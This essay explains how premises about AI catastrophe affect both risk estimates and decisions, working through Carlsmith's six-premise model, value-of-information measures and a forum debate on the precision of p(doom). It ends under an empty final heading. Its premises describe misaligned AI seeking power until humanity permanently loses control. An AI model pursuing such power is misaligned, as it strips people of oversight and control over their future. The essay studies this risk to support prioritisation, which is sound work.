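# Which premises about AI catastrophe change the risk estimate, and which change what should be done

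## What is the difference between moving the risk estimate and changing the decision?

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, under some definition of "catastrophe" and by some date. People in the field often call it p(doom), for "probability of doom". Estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern machine learning. Hinton also told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an exercise of the Forecasting Research Institute, worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it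 at 0.12%.

When estimates differ this much, people usually ask which claim explains the difference, such as one about how soon powerful AI will arrive or how hard it will be to control. Someone who has to act needs to know which claim, if it turned out differently, would change the best action. A claim can greatly change the estimate without changing the best action, or the reverse, because a decision also depends on things the estimate doesn't include.

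### From premises to a number

A premise is a claim or quantity on which an estimate or a decision rests. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) builds its risk estimate from six premises. It covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (scientific research, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that have a fairly accurate picture of what gaining power would get them. An existential catastrophe here is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. In the table below, a system is misaligned if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

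| Premise (all by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
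| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on every line above it being true, so Carlsmith can multiply them. The result is about 5%.

The table also shows how much each premise can do to the total. Suppose people turn out to be worse at containing a damaging system than Carlsmith thought, so that 80% replaces 40% in the fifth line. The total doubles, to a little over 10%. Raise the last line from 95% to certainty and the total goes from 5.1% to 5.4%, which is well within the noise. What counts in a product is the proportional change, and a premise that already stands near 100% can't rise by much. (It could still fall. Somebody who expected the AI systems to build a splendid future of their own would put the last line far lower, and Carlsmith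 discusses that view.)

He treated these numbers as rough. When he tried low-end and high-end values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had in mind that day. He also addressed the common objection that people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the product. A three-premise version of the argument again gave him about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six. Because a catastrophe could happen without all six being true, he thought the product was a percentage point or two too low.

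These figures date from 2021, and in May 2022 Carlsmith added a note putting his estimate above 10%. The premise about when the technology arrives is probably the most out of date. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers for the year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 round, which was published only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Putting Carlsmith's first premise at 95% and leaving the others unchanged would give a risk estimate of 7.5%. But the date depends on what the researchers are asked. When the question was about automating every occupation, their answer was 2098.

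The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports expert forecasts from a survey in May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event that AI directly causes and in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figure is 10%. Changing the premise about how fast AI progresses over a few years therefore changes the estimate fivefold. These figures should not be compared directly with Carlsmith's, which concern humanity losing control of its future. That could happen without mass death, and it need not follow from the death of a tenth of humanity.

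### What a decision adds

Carlsmith said at the start that he was not asking which interventions could lower the risk, and at the end he called what to do about it "a further question". Answering that question requires a list of possible actions, the direct loss from taking each one, the effect of each on the probability of catastrophe, and some view of how bad the catastrophe would be. The expected loss of an action is its direct loss plus, for each bad outcome, the badness of that outcome multiplied by its probability given that action. On the standard view, the best action is the one with the smallest expected loss.

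Suppose carrying an umbrella all day is a loss of 1 point, getting soaked is a loss of 10, and the umbrella keeps its owner perfectly dry. At a 60% chance of rain, leaving it at home has an expected loss of 6, and taking it has a loss of 1. At a 90% chance, the losses are 9 and 1. The estimate has risen by half, but taking the umbrella is still the better choice. The best choice changes only at a 10% chance of rain, where both options have an expected loss of 1. This is the decision threshold, the value of an estimate or premise at which the best action changes.

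Now suppose the umbrella is broken and prevents only 15% of the soaking. Taking it at a 60% chance of rain costs 1 point of nuisance plus 5.1 of expected wetness, which is slightly worse than the 6 for leaving it behind. At 90% it costs 8.65 against 9, so it is worth taking after all. In general, if an action costs *c*, prevents a fraction *e* of a loss *L*, and the loss has probability *p*, the action pays when

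*e* × *p* × *L* > *c*,

which puts the threshold at *p* = *c* / (*e* × *L*). With the good umbrella that is 10%; with the broken one it is 67%. Whether the difference between 60% and 90% matters can't be read off the weather forecast, however good the forecast is. It depends on the umbrella.

Before using *p* in a decision about AI, we need to know what it stands for. The decision requires the baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe without the action under discussion, and also the probability with it. Most quoted estimates give a single number and don't state what response to the problem they assume. An exception is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, which surveys experts in several rounds and lets them revise their answers. Late in 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk under two scenarios. They gave 18 of the risks a better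 than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years under business as usual, but only five under "pragmatic mitigations". The study counted outcomes such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, a much lower bar than Carlsmith's. The count is also coarse, since a risk that falls from 11% to 9% drops off the list just as one that falls from 40% to 1% does. Still, the two scenarios at least separate the risk from the response to it. The next thing to find out would be the costs of the mitigations.

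Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate already includes a forecast of how other people will respond. He gave only 65% to high-impact power-seeking partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, and he allowed that the world might still get the problem under control after a trillion dollars of damage. A small charity deciding on one grant can probably use his estimate as a baseline, because its choice will hardly alter that forecast. A group of governments considering a worldwide halt can't, because their response is part of what he was forecasting.

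### Four combinations

A premise can change both the risk estimate and the action, only the estimate, only the action, or neither. Suppose a company can release a powerful new AI system now or hold it back for six months of safety tests, which would halve the risk of catastrophe. The delay would be a loss of 1 unit and a catastrophe a loss of 1,000, and the company uses Carlsmith's six probabilities to estimate the risk of releasing now. The expected loss is about 51 units if it releases now and about 27 if it waits, so it should wait. Changing one premise at a time in this example can produce each of the four results.

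| What turns out differently | Risk of releasing now | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy after all: the chance that it is much harder falls from 40% to 0.5% | Falls from 5% to 0.06% | Changes to release |
| People are worse at containing a damaging system: 80% in place of 40% | Doubles to 10% | Still hold |
| The tests are poor and remove 1% of the risk, not half | Stays at 5% | Changes to release |
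| Permanent loss of power is certain to count as an existential catastrophe: 100% in place of 95% | Barely moves | Still hold |

The case of the poor tests is the one that a debate about p(doom) will miss. Nothing about the danger of the system has changed, and two people who agreed on every line of Carlsmith's table could still disagree about what the company should do. (That releasing now comes out best there is no comfort. It means only that this particular delay buys almost nothing, and a third option, such as better tests or no release at all, may beat both.)

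How much the probability of a premise changes also matters. In this example, the threshold for the alignment premise is about 1.6%. If one person thinks there is a 40% chance that alignment is much harder and another thinks there is an 80% chance, their risk estimates differ by a factor of two, but both should hold because both probabilities are well above the threshold.

Whether a premise changes the decision also depends on what the decision-maker cares about. Suppose the company counts only the damage to itself, and so treats a catastrophe as a loss of 20 units instead of 1,000. Its threshold for withholding the system rises from a 0.2% risk to 10%, so it releases at 5%. If people then prove worse at containing damaging systems and the risk doubles to just over 10%, the company withholds the system. At a loss of 1,000 units, it would have withheld the system at either risk, so the containment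 premise would not have changed its decision. Decision analysts have formal measures of how much a premise affects the risk estimate and how much it affects the decision, but all of them require someone to specify whose decision it is and what the options are.

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains why Carlsmith joined the AI company Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He believed he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the typical person there, but he still chose to work with them. He mostly weighed what his presence would add, what he might do elsewhere, and whether working there would distort his views or limit what he felt able to say in public. He also gave some weight to the objection that most of the misalignment danger comes from systems that disobey such a document, so improving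 its text would do little to reduce the danger, but he took the job anyway. A person could accept that objection without changing their total risk estimate, because it concerns where the risk comes from, yet it bears directly on whether the job is worth doing.

### How finely must the number be known?

In *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, Mo Putera wrote that he had read several elaborate models of p(doom) and could not tell what anyone was supposed to do differently because of them. He asked which concrete, high-level actions most alignment researchers would agree depend on the number and would benefit from careful modelling over a good guess. He also asked how precise the number has to be, suggesting that it might be enough to know which side of some threshold it falls on, or its order of magnitude (0.1%,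 1%, 10%, or more than half).

Putera took his idea of a good answer from a related debate, about when AI with broadly human-level abilities (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) will arrive. He had read a post showing that particular choices in AI governance depend on the date, from which he also concluded that "before or after about 2030" was precise enough. He could find little similar work on p(doom). For example, he was unsure whether Carlsmith's move from 5% to over 10% changed any recommendation, or even the conclusion, since Carlsmith's main point, that the risk is disturbingly large, would have been true at either figure. He credited only one model with concrete advice. Its creator, a forum writer called Froolow, put ranges of uncertainty on Carlsmith's premises and urged funders, among other things, to prepare separate strategies for a high-risk and a low-risk world instead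 of a single strategy for a medium-risk one.

Putera accepted that how fine-grained a risk estimate should be depends on who is deciding what, but he had no worked examples, so he made up thresholds to illustrate. Below a 2% risk, one should race to build AGI with less concern about unintended catastrophe. Above 10%, one should definitely not race, and in between, racing should remain a last resort. He did not defend these thresholds, but if they were right, Carlsmith's revision from about 5% to somewhere above 10% would have been enough to rule out racing, while Musk's 20% and Yampolskiy's 99.99% would lead to the same decision against it.

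## How are the two kinds of importance measured?

The table of four combinations shows what could happen when each premise is changed to a hand-picked value, but it treats far-fetched values the same as likely ones. Analysts deal with this by giving each uncertain premise a probability distribution, which lists the values it might take and how likely each one is. They can then calculate how much of the uncertainty in a risk estimate comes from one premise and, separately, how much someone would gain by learning that premise's true value before choosing what to do.

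A small model with invented numbers is enough to show both. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is

*R* = *T* × (*m* + *u*).

Here *T* is the chance that AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe arrives this century. If it arrives, *m* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe because it is misaligned, and *u* is the chance that people cause one by misusing it. (Adding *m* and *u* assumes that the two kinds of catastrophe never both happen.) A foundation takes *m* to be 10%. Two schools of forecasters disagree about *T*, and the foundation thinks 10% and 90% are equally likely. It also thinks *u* is equally likely to be 8% or 13%, whatever the value of *T*.

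The foundation can fund one of two equally expensive projects. Project A would remove 20% of the misalignment part of the risk, and B would remove 20% of the misuse part. On average *T* is 50% and *u* is 10.5%, so A removes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.10, or 1 percentage point of risk, and B removes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.105, or 1.05 points. The foundation chooses B because it removes 0.05 points more.

| *T* | *u* | Risk | Points removed by A | Points removed by B |
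|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1.8% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 13% | 2.3% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 8% | 16.2% | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 13% | 20.7% | 1.80 | 2.34 |
| Average | | 10.25% | 1.00 | 1.05 |

### How much of the spread comes from one premise

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The four risks in the table lie 8.45, 7.95, 5.95 and 10.45 points from their mean of 10.25, so the variance is about 69.8.

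Suppose the foundation learns *T* and nothing else. Its risk estimate becomes 2.05% if *T* is 10%, and 18.45% if *T* is 90%. Both are 8.2 points from the original mean, so the variance of these two estimates is 67.2. Dividing by 69.8 gives 96%. If it learns *u* instead, the estimate becomes 9% or 11.5%, only 1.25 points from the mean either way, and the same division gives about 2%. In general,

variance share of *X* = Var( E(*R* | *X*) ) / Var(*R*),

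where E(*R* | *X*) is the mean of *R* for somebody who knows *X*, and Var is the variance. Statisticians call this the first-order Sobol' index.

The two shares add up to a little under 99%. The rest comes from an interaction between the premises. An extra point on *u* raises the risk nine times as much when *T* is 90% as when it is 10%, so this part can't be assigned to either premise alone. Analysts often report a total index, which adds to each premise's share every interaction it takes part in, giving 98% for *T* and 4% for *u*. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) describes the total index as a single number that summarizes what an input contributes but no longer shows the interactions one by one. By either index, *T* accounts for nearly all of the foundation's uncertainty about the risk. If two people using this model disagreed sharply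 about p(doom), the reason would almost certainly be that they disagreed about *T*.

### What the decision-maker would gain by knowing it

Now suppose the foundation can learn *T* before it picks a project. If *T* is 10%, A removes 0.20 points on average and B removes 0.21. If *T* is 90%, A removes 1.80 and B removes 1.89. The foundation funds B in both cases, as it would have without knowing *T*, so it gains nothing from learning it.

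Learning *u*, by contrast, could change the foundation's choice. If *u* is 13%, B removes 1.3 percentage points of risk and A removes 1.0, so the foundation stays with B. If *u* is 8%, B removes only 0.8 points, so the foundation switches to A and removes 0.2 points more than it would have with B. There is a 50% chance of this switch, so learning *u* reduces risk by an extra 0.1 points on average. That is twice B's initial expected advantage over A, and a tenth of the total reduction from A.

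This gain is the information value of a premise, which decision analysts call the expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI. It is "perfect" because the decision-maker learns the premise exactly and "partial" because the other premises stay uncertain. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, define it as the difference between two expected losses. If *L*(*a*) is the loss from action *a*, then

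information value of *X* = min E( *L*(*a*) ) − E( min E( *L*(*a*) | *X* ) ),

where "min" means that the decision-maker takes the action with the smallest expected loss. The part before the minus sign is the expected loss from choosing now. The part after it is the average loss from learning *X* and then choosing. In the example, the loss is the risk that remains after the project. Choosing now leaves 9.2%, and learning *u* before choosing leaves 9.1% on average. The information value can't be negative, because somebody who learns a premise can always do what they were going to do anyway. It is also an upper limit on the worth of any study of *X*, since most studies only narrow the range.

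To see why *T* has no value here, subtract what A removes from what B removes:

0.2 × *T* × (*u* − *m*).

*T* changes the size of this difference but not its sign. Whether B beats A depends only on whether *u* is above *m*, so the decision threshold for *u* is 10%. Chávez and Henrion (1994) point out in *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* that an input can be strongly correlated with a model's output and still have no effect on which option is best. They therefore estimate how likely the difference in value between the best option and the runner-up is to turn negative. An input that adds the same amount to both values doesn't change that difference.

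The amount of uncertainty about the risk does not affect which project the foundation should choose today. If it knew that *T* was exactly 50%, the variance of its estimate would fall from 69.8 to 1.6, but B would still be the better choice by the same twentieth of a point. In *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, which uses a drug for Alzheimer's disease as its case, Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001) similarly argue that doctors and health services should choose the treatment with the best expected result, and that uncertainty about the result matters only for deciding whether to do more research. This follows from minimising expected loss, so somebody who gave extra weight to the worst cases would not accept it.

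### How likely, and with what effect?

Many people would find it more natural to use the probability of a decision change, which is the chance that the best action after learning *X* differs from the one they would have chosen without it. In the foundation's case this probability is 50% for *u* and zero for *T*, so it ranks the premises in the same order as the information value does.

But the chance of a switch can be a badly misleading guide to the size of the information value. Suppose *u* is equally likely to be 9.9% or 11.1%. The average is still 10.5%, B is still the first choice, and there is still a 50% chance that learning *u* would make the foundation switch to A. But switching would now reduce risk by only 0.01 points more than B would, because the two projects are almost equally good at 9.9%. The information value is therefore 0.005 points, a twentieth of its previous value.

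Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, made this argument about medical decisions. Analysts in that field had been judging a recommendation's sensitivity by how close an input was to the threshold where the recommendation would change, or by how likely such a change was. Felli and Hazen objected that these measures leave out how much the patient gains from the change. That gain is often small, so the measures can greatly overstate how sensitive a decision is. Felli and Hazen proposed using information value instead, and supported their case by revisiting three published problems.

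In a follow-up letter, *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, Felli and Hazen (1999) expressed the information value as the probability of a change in decision multiplied by the average payoff that the decision-maker would lose by not changing. For the foundation, that is 50% × 0.2 = 0.1 points.

The letter reworks a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment was surgery followed by radiation, which gave patients an average of 108 extra weeks of life, adjusted for poor health. The original analysts had varied the inputs and concluded that the choice was sensitive to five of them, including the risk of dying in surgery and the extra benefit of combining the two treatments. Felli and Hazen found that knowing any one of these five exactly would be worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The most valuable input to know was the chance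 of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which was not among the five. Knowing every input exactly would be worth about six weeks.

These figures depend on probability distributions that Felli and Hazen had to construct from the ranges and remarks in the original article. They also left the decision-maker to judge how large a gain must be to matter, and a patient might well care about nine days. Their reanalysis still shows that the two methods can identify different inputs to study, even when applied to the same model.

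Engineers face a simpler version of the problem when deciding whether to strengthen a structure. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, give an example in which a failure would cost 100 million and strengthening costs 1 million and removes practically all the risk. Strengthening is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 1%. The present estimate is 0.74%, so the engineer does nothing. If an inspection of one part raised the estimate to 1.1%, strengthening would come out ahead by 0.1 million on average, and at 5% it would come out ahead by 4 million. If the inspection lowered the estimate to almost nothing, that result would have no information value, because the engineer would have left the structure alone anyway.

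Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, report both measures for a made-up choice among three systems that protect against an extreme load. The cheap system costs €13 million, the middle one €15 million and the strong one €17 million. Adding expected damage brings the totals to €18.3 million, €15.8 million and €17.1 million, so the middle system is best.

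| Uncertain premise | Chance that learning it changes the choice | Information value |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the load | 37% | €336,000 |
| Strength of the cheap system | 36% | €459,000 |
| Strength of the middle system | 7% | €81,000 |
| Cost of exceeding the system's capacity | 1% | €2,000 |
| Strength of the strong system | 0% | €0 |

The typical load and the strength of the cheap system are about equally likely to change the choice, but information about the strength is worth over a third more. Dividing each information value by its probability gives the average gain when the choice changes, which is about €0.9 million for the load and €1.3 million for the strength. Straub and colleagues nevertheless recommend reporting the probability of a change alongside the information value, because it is easier to explain. Decision-makers told there is a 1% chance of changing course are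 likely to accept the remaining uncertainty. If the probability is zero, the information value is zero too, so a small probability is usually reassuring, but a large one needs checking against the size of the gain.

The table leaves out how large the greatest load will actually be. Knowing this in advance would be worth €1.88 million to the buyer, more than anything in the table. Straub and colleagues omit it because nobody can find it out beforehand. Even a perfect understanding of the climate or the river would not let anyone predict the particular flood. They recommend comparing each premise with what the buyer would gain by knowing everything that can be known, which is €0.92 million here, rather than with the €2.3 million gain from foreseeing the future.

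### A waste site and a flood basin

The foundation's numbers were chosen so that the two measures would give different results. The measures can also differ in real decisions. Switzerland had to choose among three regions for an underground store of nuclear waste. One of the 13 criteria was erosion, for which the geologists estimated the probability that the store would be exposed within a million years. Straub and colleagues used their model to find out which uncertainties mattered to the choice, assuming that the best region is the one with the lowest probability of exposure.

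One input was rock uplift, the average rate at which the ground rises. Faster uplift raises the probability of exposure in all three regions, and uplift has a large variance share in each, so studying it would help a geologist estimate the danger at any site. But its information value is zero, because the Nördlich Lägern region has the lowest probability of exposure whatever the uplift turns out to be. Uplift therefore has the same role in this choice as *T* has in the foundation's.

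Another input, how deeply a glacier could cut into a certain class of rock, affected only Nördlich Lägern, so it didn't cancel out when the regions were compared. Its information value was also zero, because Nördlich Lägern kept its lead across practically the whole range of values. No input in the model had any information value for this choice. Straub and colleagues concluded that the model was already good enough for the purpose, and that more data on its inputs would not change the decision.

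That conclusion holds only for the question they asked. Their analysis covers one criterion and ignores differences in cost, although the Swiss body in charge of the search did choose Nördlich Lägern after weighing all the criteria. The analysis also assumes that the waste will go to one of the three regions. If the government were deciding whether any of them was safe enough, it could reject all three, and the rate of uplift might then determine its decision.

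Straub and colleagues' other case is a hypothetical decision about whether to build one flood basin, an area of land that would hold back river water during a flood, on the Danube in Bavaria. The model was still under development. The basin would cost €41.8 million and prevent an expected €48.5 million of damage over 100 years, for an expected net benefit of about €6.7 million. The table gives the results for three of the 14 uncertain inputs.

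| Uncertain premise | Variance share | Information value |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect damage, as a proportion of direct damage | 34% | €215,000 |
| Height of the dikes | 5% | €200 |
| Rate at which water flows out through a broken dike | 1% | €0 |

Here indirect damage stands out on both measures. The height of the dikes accounts for a noticeable part of the spread, but knowing it is worth almost nothing. A premise changes the decision only if it eliminates the whole margin of nearly €7 million, and the height of the dikes almost never does so within its plausible range.

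These results assume a discount rate of 2% a year, meaning that a benefit counts for about 2% less for each year it is delayed. Most of the basin's cost comes at the start, but it prevents damage for a century, so a lower rate favours building it. At 1%, preventing a euro of damage every year for the century is worth nearly 50% more than at 2%, and the expected net benefit rises to €27.7 million. The information values of all 14 inputs fall to about zero, because no single input is now likely to make the basin a bad investment. The lower rate multiplies the value of every possible amount of prevented damage by the same number, which widens the spread but leaves each input's share of the variance unchanged.

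The information values are highest at a discount rate of around 2.5%, because the costs and benefits balance there and almost any news might change the choice. The discount rate is partly a judgement about how much the future matters, so hydrologists can't measure it. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about the river and rightly disagree about whether to pay for a study of indirect damage.

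The variance shares were a good guide to the flood basin and a poor one to the waste site because Straub and colleagues took the variance of a different quantity in each case. At the waste site, they used the danger in each region. For the basin, they used the net benefit of building, which is the difference between building and not building. Anything that affects both options equally cancels out of that difference before the variance is calculated.

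The foundation could likewise calculate the variance of the difference between its two projects instead of the variance of the risk. The share of *T* would then fall from 96% to 1.5%, and the share of *u* would rise from 2% to 60%, with the remaining 38% due to interaction. These shares show much better what matters to the foundation's choice, and calculating them requires no more data. But they don't show how close the decision is to its threshold, which can matter a lot, as the effect of the discount rate on the basin shows.

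### When variance is a fair guide

The two measures agree exactly in one kind of decision. Suppose the foundation has to publish a single number *a* for the risk instead of choosing a project, and its loss is the squared distance from the true risk, (*R* − *a*)², which is called quadratic loss. An error of two points is then four times as bad as an error of one, and an overestimate is as bad as an underestimate of the same size.

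If it has to publish now, its best choice is the mean of *R*, and the expected loss is by definition the variance of *R*. If it learns *X* first, its best choice is the new mean, E(*R* | *X*), and the expected loss is whatever variance is left, which averages E( Var(*R* | *X*) ). The information value is the difference:

Var(*R*) − E( Var(*R* | *X*) ) = Var( E(*R* | *X*) ).

The right-hand side is the numerator of the variance share. If the foundation learned everything, it could publish the exact risk and its loss would be zero, so the most it could gain is Var(*R*), which is the denominator. A premise's variance share is therefore its information value as a fraction of the value of knowing everything. Straub and colleagues set out this derivation in a 2021 paper, though the result was already known.

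In the foundation's model, learning *T* would now remove 96% of the expected loss, and learning *u* 2%. The foundation's beliefs about AI are the same in either case, but it should study *T* if its job is to publish a risk estimate and *u* if it has to choose between the two projects.

The derivation assumes that the decision-maker can set *a* to any value on a continuous scale, that the aim is to match the uncertain quantity, and that the action doesn't alter that quantity. It also assumes that errors in either direction are equally bad and that the loss grows with the square of the error. Sizing a water system for unknown demand nearly meets these conditions, except that too little capacity usually does more harm than too much. Some work on estimates also fits. For example, Jackson and colleagues used reductions in variance to find the weakest parts of a model whose purpose was to estimate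 how common HIV is among men who have sex with men in London.

Most of the choices about AI in the previous section are instead between a few separate options, such as whether a company releases a system or holds it back, or whether a government races or doesn't. These options are separated by a threshold, and even a large change in the estimate doesn't affect the choice unless it crosses that threshold. How much to spend on safety is a continuous choice, but people spend money on safety to lower the risk, not to match it.

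Variance shares can still give the right order when the conditions hold only roughly. Straub and colleagues changed their example of the three protection systems so that the buyer could choose any strength. The loss was not quadratic, since the buyer paid for strength and for any damage. Uncertainty about the system's actual strength had an information value of 47% of the maximum and a variance share of 30%. The figures were 39% and 26% for the typical load, and 6% and 2% for the cost of failure. The variance shares were all lower than the information values, but anyone who used them would still have studied the right premise first. This is a single invented example, and Straub and colleagues call for a systematic comparison of the two measures in continuous decisions.

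The variance measure can mislead even people who only publish forecasts, because they may be reporting something other than a mean. *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* (Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues, 2018) treats the forecast as the decision and the rule for scoring it as the payoff. In its example, an analyst forecasts the time until a critical event. Two factors may each make the event come sooner, and the analyst is unsure how strong either one is. By the variance measure, the second factor is 19% more important than the first. But that measure is based on quadratic loss, which only rewards getting the mean right, and the analyst is reporting a whole probability distribution (how likely the event is by each date). Under a score that compares the whole distribution with what happens, the second factor is about 11% less important than the first.

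Analysts have a good practical reason to keep using variance. Calculating the information value requires a list of options and a loss for each outcome, and the person who builds a model often has neither. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that a forecast may serve several decisions, some of which nobody has thought of yet. This is true of published estimates of AI risk, which companies, governments and charities read for different reasons. Analysts can calculate each premise's variance share once and publish it with the estimate. It is a mistake to treat the resulting ranking as a guide to action, because which premise matters to a reader depends on that reader's options and losses.

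### Premises taken together

Adding up the information values of individual premises usually gives the wrong total. Suppose the foundation can now choose to fund neither project, and counts the cost of either one as equal to half a percentage point of risk. On average, B is still the best choice, with a net gain of 0.55 points. But if *T* is 10%, B removes only about 0.2 points of risk, which is less than its cost, so the foundation would fund neither project.

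| What the foundation learns first | Information value, in points of risk |
|---|---|
| *T* only | 0.145 |
| *u* only | 0.100 |
| *T* and *u* together | 0.235 |

The new option makes *T*, which previously had no value, the more valuable of the two premises, although nothing about the risk has changed. The values of learning *T* alone and *u* alone add up to 0.245 points, slightly more than the 0.235 from learning both. The sum is higher because a foundation that knows *T* is 10% will fund neither project whatever *u* is, so learning *u* as well adds less than learning *u* alone.

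The sum can also be too small. If you win a prize for correctly guessing whether two hidden coins show the same face, seeing one coin leaves your chance of winning at 50%, so neither coin has any information value by itself. Seeing both guarantees the prize. Premises about AI could combine in the same way. For example, a safety test might be worth running only if it detects dangerous behaviour and the company would act on the result. Someone who doubts both might decide to run the test only after becoming sure of both.

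An analyst who discards every premise with an information value of zero may therefore discard two that together would have changed the decision. To avoid this, the analyst can calculate the value of learning several premises at once, using the same formula with a group in place of *X*. Straub and colleagues did this at the waste site for rock uplift and the base level of erosion at another reference point. High uplift together with a low base level made exposure much more likely, but in all three regions, so learning both premises still had no value for the choice.

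## Would the same safety work be worth doing at a 1% risk and at a 90% risk?

On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, harsimony argued in *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* that the exact value of p(doom) hardly matters. Carl Shulman, who works on how to set priorities between causes, disagreed in a comment on the post. Putera later raised the question of how precise the number has to be in *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*

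Harsimony thought it plausible that AI has more than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, while nuclear war, pandemics and the other dangers each seem to fall below 1%. If so, AI is already the largest existential risk at 1%, and raising the estimate to 99% wouldn't change its rank. Harsimony also argued that the AI safety field probably has to try as many things as possible, and quickly, so its list of projects and the resources for them would be much the same at 1% as at 99%. Harsimony challenged readers to name a project that they would fund at a risk of 1% to 10% but exclude at 90% to 99%, or the other way round.

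Shulman replied that his own experience of setting priorities was the opposite. He would "happily accept" robust, broadly credible estimates of the risk over billions of dollars for reducing it. Funders need such estimates, he wrote, to set the budget for each cause and to decide how good a project must be to get any money. He thought it even more important that the size of the risk can determine whether an intervention does good or harm. For example, whether racing to build AGI does good depends on how the danger of an accident compares with the danger of somebody else getting AGI first and misusing it. He expected companies and governments to make the same comparison when deciding how much accident risk to accept and how long to delay a system for safety tests.

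### Which of them is right?

Harsimony's ranking holds for natural dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the total risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century and the risk from AI at 1 in 10. McAleese argues that when the gaps are this wide, estimates only need to be of the right order of magnitude to compare risks. The risks from human-made dangers are closer to the risk from AI. Someone who puts engineered pandemics at 3% would rank AI second if its risk were 1% and first if it were 10%. Some people put the AI risk below 1%, including the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, who put it at 0.12%.

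Dagon, a commenter on the post, similarly wrote that people don't agree even on the order of magnitude of the risk, or on whether a 1% risk applies to the next 10 years or the next 80. Harsimony accepted that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" better described what doesn't matter. That is a large concession, because 1% and 99% are about two orders of magnitude apart.

Dagon also objected that a donation may not do the most good when spent on the largest risk, because its value depends on how much it can reduce the risk. Suppose a donor could remove either a thousandth of the AI risk or a fiftieth of a 1% risk from pandemics. The pandemic project removes 0.02 percentage points. The AI project removes 0.01 points if the AI risk is 10%, and 0.09 points if it is 90%. AI is the larger risk in both cases, but the donor should prefer the pandemic project until the AI estimate reaches 20%. Shulman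 was therefore right that the AI estimate can determine how to divide money between causes, even when it stays within harsimony's range. Harsimony agreed with Dagon that it matters how much a project can reduce the risk, and knew of no work that directly estimated how much different projects lower p(doom).

In replying to Shulman, harsimony also claimed that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% would both make the future ten times more valuable in expectation. That is true only of the second cut, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, which makes the future only a tenth more valuable. But harsimony's conclusion that the two cuts are equally valuable is still correct, because both add 9 percentage points to the chance of survival and so reduce the expected loss by the same amount.

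Harsimony and Shulman were partly addressing different questions when they discussed whether the risk estimate can turn a good intervention into a bad one. Harsimony answered that everyone who builds or governs AI should ideally already take great care at a 1% risk of extinction, and so would gain nothing from a narrower range of estimates. But Shulman was describing how these people will decide, not how they should. Musk, for example, puts the risk at about 20% and runs a company that builds advanced AI. Harsimony also took Shulman to mean that he would rather know for certain that the risk was, say, 10% than see billions spent on reducing it. But Shulman had asked for values that were broadly credible. A single funder who privately learned the true figure might change a few grants, whereas a figure that every company and government believed could change far more decisions.

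Shulman gave no thresholds, and Putera complained about this. Putera made up his own thresholds for racing to illustrate what he had hoped to find in Shulman's comment.

### Why an estimate can move and leave the action alone

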